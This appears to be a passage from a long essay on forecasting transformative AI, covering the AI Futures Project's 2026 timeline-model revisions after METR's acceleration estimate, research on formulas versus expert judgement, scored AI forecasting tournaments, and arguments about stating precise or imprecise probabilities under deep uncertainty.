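His median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements and a shorter estimated doubling time (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He also lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If his new doubling time of four months holds, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

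### From time horizons to coding speed-up

Two problems with the time horizon led the modellers to change the model's anchor in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that they didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed strongly about whether doublings would get shorter, which could change the date enormously. They therefore gave most weight to a new anchor, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the speed-up today is *U*, and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches the level *A* of an automated coder is

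*d* × log₂[(*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. Reaching the required speed-up then takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

| Changed input | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required speed-up is 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
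| Speed-up today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2 | May 2029 |

With the new anchor, the required level changes the date by only a few months, as its designers wanted. But the date is now sensitive to today's speed-up, and estimates of that ranged from almost nothing to a factor of four. An experiment by METR (2026) found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered unreliable and probably too low, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, reported an average of 4. In another survey by METR (2026), people typically reported that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after weighing several such figures in his head. The staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he chose 5, partly out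 of deference to Lifland and another researcher.

The modellers also tried a third anchor, the revenue of AI companies, and found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs. The agreement is somewhat informative because he guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But he chose all the inputs himself, and inputs that lead to automated coding in about 2028 may well seem plausible to someone who expects it then. The modellers acknowledged this risk, and Lifland had looked at the simple version's output before setting his own values.

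Each of them then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which felt too confident to him, so he lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier because reality was keeping up with about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. These were the final forecasts:

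| Forecaster | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same equations and had read the same evidence. The forty-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 90th percentiles comes from their inputs and the adjustments they made afterwards.

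### November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared less than three months later. It reported that the pace had doubled, but this was a rough estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline was the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

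From this, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (four-fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). This is a bigger effect than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If progress grew with the square root of research labour, for example, AI would need to have the same effect as nearly tripling the staff. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

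METR's estimate also involves a lot of judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If AI's share was 80% across METR's whole range, the speed-up due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, and at the low end the model's error would be much smaller. Tadepalli thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration, which would reduce AI's share. But Anthropic had just told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubled pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

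To revise their dates, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and input ranges but discarded every simulated future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match 1.7. In the remaining futures, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027. They then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because futures that met the first condition were typically growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

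Filtering is a sound way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is right. But the trajectories that pass are the extreme ones, and they may match the observation for the wrong reason. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the structure before November, and thought that a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if the structure was wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is wrong is now

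(0.1 × 0.30) ÷ (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

Filtering ignores this possibility, because every surviving trajectory obeys the original equations.

Lifland and colleagues therefore supplemented the filtered model by extrapolating research taste, the speed-ups that staff reported, and Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research was automated. These simpler methods gave dates for SAR between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 is a judgement based on all these results. They also tried to find which assumption had led to their error, considering both inputs and equations, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

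In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson revises his own views, not the group's model. He divides the feedback loop of AI improving AI into three stages: how much useful research labour more capable AI provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power is limited, and how much more capable AI becomes as a result. He had greatly underestimated the first. He changed his mind only a little about the second, because a doubled pace of progress rules out the most severe shortages of computing power but not shortages that begin later. He points out that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to raise their estimate for at least one stage.

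The revised model is as sensitive to judgement as its predecessors. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant that splits research taste into two skills. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The other is knowing whether a good test score means that a system is useful, which is much harder to check. Nobody has measured how fast the second skill improves. If both improve at the rate that Lifland and colleagues assume, the variant puts the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029.

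### Whether such models only restate beliefs

Lifland had defended this kind of modelling in a 2025 exchange with another critic of the AI 2027 model. He argued that forecasting AGI is important and that no one can take all the relevant factors into account without estimating some of them by intuition. He said a published model at least lets others see those estimates, unlike a vague justification. The critic answered that readers cannot reproduce an intuition, so they cannot tell where the numbers came from. He also thought that two assumptions about acceleration had fixed the 2027 date almost regardless of the other inputs. He did not object to publishing such models, but wanted those assumptions stated up front, with tests of how changing them affects the results.

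The November surprise supports Lifland's view on transparency. The model gave a probability for a specific speed-up in a specific month, so METR's estimate could count as evidence against it within three months. If Kokotajlo had said only that SAR would probably come around 2028, the same estimate would hardly have contradicted him. People outside the group could also change the model's assumptions, as ronbodkin did about a week after the November revision. But transparency doesn't make the model accurate, and a reader who took the 4% at face value in August would have been badly prepared for November.

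It also partly supports the critic. The modellers wrote that they themselves found the acceleration very unexpected, so their equations had not led them to expect anything beyond what they already believed. When a model's inputs are its builders' beliefs, its forecasts will tend to miss the same developments that its builders fail to expect.

But such a model can do more than restate beliefs. People don't see all the consequences of what they believe, and a calculation can reveal some that they dislike. This happened to Kokotajlo in December 2025, when his model gave a later date than he expected and he moved his forecast towards it. If SAR arrives in 2027, he would have done better to trust his intuition.

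In that case the original AI 2027 calculation, with its coding error, will also have been closer to the actual date than the corrected one, which moved Lifland's median to November 2029. The corrections were still right, because the error made the program compute something its builders did not believe. So even a correct forecast of a single arrival date is poor evidence that the assumptions behind it were true.

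## Whether written models forecast better than intuition

Hundreds of scored predictions can show whether one forecasting method tends to beat another, but a single outcome, such as the date transformative AI arrives, is poor evidence about the method that predicted it. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1940s, on questions such as which patients will recover and which students will do well. Forecasts of AI progress now have a scored record too, although it is short.

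### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcomes. He found 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one counts, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In a typical example, 14 counsellors predicted students' first-year college grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes and reading test scores and a personal statement. A formula that used only high-school grades and one aptitude test beat 11 of the 14.

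In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas.

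Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formulas don't have to be good to predict better than intuition. His examples included Lewis Goldberg's study of clinicians diagnosing psychosis or neurosis, and a study in which judges predicted the grades of graduate students. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

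| Method | Psychosis or neurosis | Graduate grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Equation fitted to the judge | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Random weights in the right direction | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to past outcomes, tried on new cases | 0.46 | 0.57 |

An equation that imitates a judge's predictions can be more accurate than the judge because it always gives the same answer to the same evidence, while people are influenced by mood, tiredness and the previous case. But equations with random weights did about as well as the imitations, so the judges' own weights added almost nothing. The useful knowledge was which cues to look at and whether each made the outcome more or less likely. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing cues but bad at combining them.

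This suggests that an equation fitted to the professor's answers about sixty imaginary futures might forecast better than she does. It could probably put those futures in a sensible order. But a correlation measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the outcomes, so a formula whose dates were all ten years too late would score as well as an accurate one. Turning a score into a date requires past cases in which transformative AI arrived, and there are none. The engineer instead uses a threshold he has guessed. His spreadsheet will be as consistent as Meehl's formulas, but nobody has fitted it to outcomes, and the studies provide little evidence about formulas of that kind.

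Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. But experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find exceptions too often. Forecasters face the same decision whenever they consider departing from their model in an all-things-considered forecast. Halstead did so when he lowered his model's figure in August 2026. Far too few of these adjustments have been scored to tell whether they help.

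### Forecasters with one big theory

The best evidence for avoiding theory comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over nearly two decades, he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gives every answer the same probability.

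Tetlock also gave the forecasters a questionnaire about how they think. He called people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many smaller ideas "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs were too confident, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, where they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit their theory.

Someone who thinks that computing power settles everything about AI resembles one of Tetlock's hedgehogs, who rely on a single theory, and so does someone who is sure that language models are a dead end. Foxes use several rough models and notice when these disagree, so their success doesn't support the professor's distrust of all such theories. Formal statistical models beat both groups in Tetlock's data, explaining on average about 47% of the variation in outcomes, while even the best people explained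 only about 20%. His results therefore count against commitment to a single theory, whether or not anyone has written it down. However, people chose their own styles of thinking, so foxes may have had other advantages.

### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions saved lives. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to find out where they disagreed, but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or predict politics decades ahead do not, however confident they feel.

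Transformative AI meets neither condition for reliable intuition, because it would happen at most once and no one has practised predicting it. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals often have real expertise in one part of their work and none in another, without noticing where it stops. This is a reason to doubt that an expert's intuition about smaller matters extends to forecasting transformative AI.

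A written model wouldn't necessarily forecast transformative AI better than intuition. Kahneman and Klein thought that formulas beat people in fairly irregular environments because they pick up weak patterns and apply them consistently. But finding those patterns first requires cases with known outcomes, and neither modelers nor intuitive forecasters have such cases for transformative AI.

Questions about next year's AI systems come closer to meeting the conditions, because benchmark scores have followed fairly steady trends and forecasters find out within months whether they were right.

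### The 2022 tournament

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on two benchmarks. They predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, would be 12.7% by June 2022, but the best system reached 50.3%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters' predictions were too low again in his next contest, and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

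A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
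|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters, whom Tetlock's later tournaments were the first to select, are the closest thing to a tested group of foxes. They did worse than the specialists on these questions, plausibly because they had learned from geopolitics that dramatic change is rarer than people expect. That rule works well for coups and treaties, and it may have been the implicit model behind their AI forecasts.

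The tournament's superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also more than thirty times too high. The tournament is therefore a poor basis for concluding that technology in general moves faster than forecasters expect.

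Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, much as Meehl would have predicted. One rule assumed nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, since many concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Even so, skilled people with eight or more arguments in their heads did not improve on a trend line, which is about the simplest explicit model there is.

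### Forecasts for 2025

A group more sympathetic to AI made better forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts a year later.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Known at the start | Median forecast | Result |
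|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

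The benchmark forecasts are good, and hardly anyone seems to have used an elaborate model to make them. Several dozen people explained their answers. On RE-Bench, the moderate forecasters mostly looked at past rates of improvement. Many of the lowest forecasts came with no real argument, and one person called theirs "a naive guess". A few people predicted scores above 1.82, the highest average the tasks allow, so they can't have used a model that included the scoring rules.

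Forecasts for Cybench were the least accurate among the benchmarks. Epoch AI found that people who explained their answers often said the tasks were hard, without extrapolating the trend. Many also assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. A reader could not infer that assumption from a forecast of 62% alone.

The revenue forecast combined two errors. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, which accounts for the rest of the miss. Most of the 33 people who explained their answers wrote something as vague as "extrapolate previous trends", so they would have trouble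 working out which error they had made.

### Forecasts for 2026

Todd's October 2026 review covers a more varied set of forecasters, including Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

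Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more bullish forecast than most of the panel's. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on a set of competitive programming problems by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three of his formal forecasts had results inside his range, and two were much too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

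The AI Digest's respondents predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, while a panel of selected experts, forecasting later and for a later date, gave a figure that was far too low. Neither group had to write down a model. Most of the AI Digest's respondents had chosen to follow AI news closely and expected fast progress, which probably mattered more than how they reached their numbers.

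Forecasters of all kinds did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd says there has been none. Someone who had predicted the economic effect directly from benchmark results would have wrongly expected a large one.

### How AI 2027 has done

AI 2027 is the most detailed written forecast graded so far. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

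The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI rise from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this becomes 32 to 51 months, so the rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. This assumes that progress stays at the same percentage of the scenario's pace, and in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly later on.

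Individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, while the actual best was 74.5%. The forecasters also graded their own work, and their choice of method affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from 65% to 75%. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of their model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the curve they had published, which contained a mistake.

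The scenario was a quarter too fast, which is a respectable result given that many readers took it for science fiction. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. Some of its predictions were too low. For example, it put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

It is less clear how much credit the modelling deserves, because the scenario drew on a great deal of judgement as well as calculations. In February its authors thought AI's contribution to research was behind schedule. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimate put it five months ahead. Their newer and more careful model had not predicted this, so the older scenario was more accurate on that one quantity.

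### Mathematics

The biggest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the median from the previous year's survey as 27 years away, or about 2050. If the two figures are comparable, the forecast date had moved later.

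In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", as described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 20 November, a mathematician announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Two organisations behind the proof checker endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

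Other groups' forecasts were closer but still far off. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, and leading forecasters still gave 5% in the summer of 2026.

A median that is 28 years too late is a smaller error than it looks. With a constant hazard rate, a forecaster whose median was 2054 would have given about a 4% chance of success by September 2026, and events with a 4% chance do happen. The wording of the milestone matters too. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the AI work alone and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. The Riemann proof wouldn't qualify, because a person guided the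 search and released code instead of a paper. The question's 18 forecasters gave a median of August 2035.

### Hidden assumptions behind the misses

Todd explains his errors unusually well. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the older one. He often chose a number halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

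Forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that many other forecasters gave even more weight to the older trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April survey, when the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and the median expert expected 3.4. Growing from 1.5 to 3.5 hours takes log₂(3.5 ÷ 1.5), or 1.22 doublings. With 8.4 months left in the year, that implies a doubling time of 6.9 months for the superforecasters and, by the same calculation, 7.1 for the experts, almost exactly METR's long-run figure of seven months. Todd's forecast of six hours, from the same starting point, implies 4.2 months. By May, Mythos had almost reached the survey's end-of-2026 medians.

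The experts' date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon doesn't fit that trend. If they meant the middle of 2030, getting there from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of 34 months. They may have expected progress to slow abruptly in 2027, they may have answered the two questions separately, or the two medians may come from different people. A forecaster who had drawn a single curve would have seen the bend and had to explain it.

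Todd's second mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A linear forecast adds two points a year and reaches 12% four years later. But scores often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor each year. Here the odds slightly more than doubled, and four more years of the same growth would bring the score to 42%.

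The scale doesn't explain everything, though. The FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024 until OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. A forecaster at the end of 2025, when the score was 40.7%, could have extended the previous year's progress in four ways to predict the score at the end of 2026.

| Starting score | Same number of points each year | Same growth in odds each year |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, with o3 | 57% | 60% |
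| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |

The true figure was 94% by September. The starting point affected these forecasts more than the scale did, and "I extrapolated the trend" would describe all four. S-curves can also mislead. Some of the people who overestimated SWE-Bench Verified argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but scores on this benchmark stalled at 81%.

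Todd had assumed a large gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. That assumption was sensible, and many researchers probably shared it. Someone who held it could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still been astonished in September.

These explanations are not equally well supported. Todd's is his own account of his past reasoning, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give some reason to distrust such accounts. The doubling times come from curves fitted directly to the forecasts, but a superforecaster may have reached 3.5 hours without thinking of any trend. Written models make the diagnosis easier. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates in April 2026, they could list what had changed, so anyone who disagreed with the new dates could dispute a specific estimate. One change was a cut in Kokotajlo's estimate of the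 doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Kahneman and Klein would expect this where feedback is quick. But the predictions of Steinhardt's forecasters were too low two contests in a row.

### Why the winners may not have the best method

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of writing a model down. Company leaders see results from unreleased systems, and they also benefit from getting investors excited. Superforecasters know a lot about forecasting but usually less about AI. A fairer test would be to give similar people the same briefing, have half of them build a small model before answering, and score both halves on the same questions.

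Skill is also hard to separate from temperament. A person who always expects a technology to progress 50% faster than its trend would have done badly at forecasting hydrogen, but will beat more careful colleagues when progress speeds up. Nearly all the scored AI forecasts come from such a period.

The number of questions also exaggerates how much evidence there is. Suppose one forecaster held the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament. If the outcomes were independent, she would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and their occurrence would be strong evidence against her view of AI. But all four depended on language models getting much better at reasoning. If she thought a single breakthrough would bring all of them, the joint chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The later misses on FrontierMath, programming and the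 Millennium problems largely have the same cause, so a forecaster who got everything on the list wrong may have made only one mistake, about reasoning models.

Transformative AI also differs from the short-range questions on which forecasters can be scored. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks, so it gave no reason to believe one side of that debate over the other. Epoch AI similarly found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores indicate how far AI still has to go. They could make identical, correct forecasts for every benchmark next year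 and still give dates for transformative AI that are decades apart.

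## Whether to state a probability under deep uncertainty

Scores on short-range forecasts won't soon settle when transformative AI will arrive, so some people conclude that nobody should put a probability on the date. Others would allow a range of probabilities, and still others think anyone who has to act needs a single number, however shaky.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

An insurer can use past claims to estimate about how many houses will burn down next year, but not which ones. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called this "risk" and reserved the word "uncertainty" for cases in which people have no sound way to measure the probabilities.

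Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's uncertainty, which concerns only probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term when analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, which models describe the forces at work, what probabilities to put into those models, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, gives a shorter definition that leaves out the value of outcomes, and uses the next fifty years of energy and transport as an example.

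Transformative AI meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty, whereas next year's benchmark scores are uncertain in a much more ordinary way. Forecasters disagree about the model, such as whether more computing power is enough or AI still lacks some important idea. They also disagree about the numbers, such as how much AI already speeds up programmers. And two people who predict the same dates can disagree about whether an early arrival would be good, given that it would bring both faster medical progress and greater dangers.

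The definition includes disagreement, so two planners can face deep uncertainty together even when each is sure of a probability. Deep uncertainty alone therefore doesn't imply that either planner should give up their number.

### The case for a range

Philosophers call a person's degree of belief a credence. A precise credence is one number, and an imprecise credence is a range or, more exactly, a set of probability functions. The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise credences as the right response to unspecific evidence, even for someone with unlimited time and computing power.

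The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* sets out Joyce's argument, which distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. The evidence about each is evenly balanced, so someone with precise credences gives heads 50% for both. But there is far more evidence about the first coin. Joyce would keep 50% for a coin known to be fair and give the untested one a range, perhaps from 0 to 100%.

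Defenders of precision reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence changes their probabilities. If both now land heads, Laplace's rule raises the chance of heads on the next toss to 50.5% for the tested coin and to 67% for the untested one. Similarly, it is useful to ask a forecaster how far a surprising report from METR would move her estimate. But this reply doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin, while a range of probabilities can.

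In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two numbers, a Belief and a Plausibility. He imagines a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star covers one face in six, so the Belief is 17%. The evidence against it covers two faces, so the Plausibility is the remaining 67%. Someone who had to give one probability might say 33%, because one of the three visible faces has a star. Lohn writes about AI catastrophes, but a forecaster could also report a Belief and a Plausibility for transformative AI by 2035, and the gap between them would show how much she thinks she doesn't know.

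The method also shows how much a single percentage can leave out. For example, two independent experts might be 15% and 20% certain that an event will happen. If the rest of each expert's answer is ignorance, combining the answers gives a Belief of 32%, because the two support each other. If the rest is certainty that the event *won't* happen, one standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn concedes that different combination rules can disagree and sometimes give paradoxical results, and that experts' figures for the strength of the evidence are still guesses.

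### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact credence even in cases where the evidence is strange, because nobody has explained how a person with a range of credences should act. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. He admits that it seems absurd to insist on a probability of exactly 54% that the next object will be toothpaste.

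Suppose the professor's credence in transformative AI by the end of 2035 ranges from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker tells her he will offer her bet A and then immediately bet B. She cares only about the money.

| | Arrives by 2035 | Does not arrive by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

At a probability *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is between −$5 and $12.50 across her range of probabilities. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is between −$7.50 and $10. It seems natural that she may accept or reject either bet. But then she may reject both and give up a guaranteed $5. Nobody with a precise credence would reject both, because they would accept A if *p* is below 60% and B if it is above 40%.

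She could avoid the problem by always betting on the midpoint of her range, 45%. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support exactly 45%, it is also too vague to establish that she should pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if transformative AI arrives. In a later correction, Elga credits Sarah Moss with showing a worse problem, which is that the midpoint rule can lead to a certain loss. Suppose the professor is torn between three views, each of which gives 80% to a different period (before 2030, during the 2030s, or after the 2030s or never) and 10% to each of the others. The midpoint for every period is 45%, so she would pay $45 for a $100 ticket on each period. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she is certain to lose $35.

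A more cautious rule, under which the bettor chooses the option whose lowest expected value across her range of probabilities is highest, does better than Elga first thought. If she has already taken A, adding B turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a sure gain of $5, so she will take B. Foreseeing this, she takes A as well. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend this rule against Elga, who has acknowledged that some such rules forbid refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, go further and argue that a rational person may sometimes refuse both.

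So Elga hasn't shown that ranges are irrational. But his question about how to act on a range has several competing answers, and a reader of a report that says "10% to 80%" can't tell which one the forecaster would use.

Ranges are also hard to score. Ordinary tournaments can use a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem showing that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A tournament that accepted ranges therefore could not reward honest answers this way.

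### Refusing to give a number

The best-known argument for giving no probability concerns human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. They think extinction forecasts have none of these.

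They accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. But they think neither the extinction of animal species nor the industrial revolution provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts to larger ones and using physics to calculate what size of impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for the inventions and government decisions that AI risk depends on.

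A forecaster who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could still have an excellent track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never states a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score, which squares the errors.

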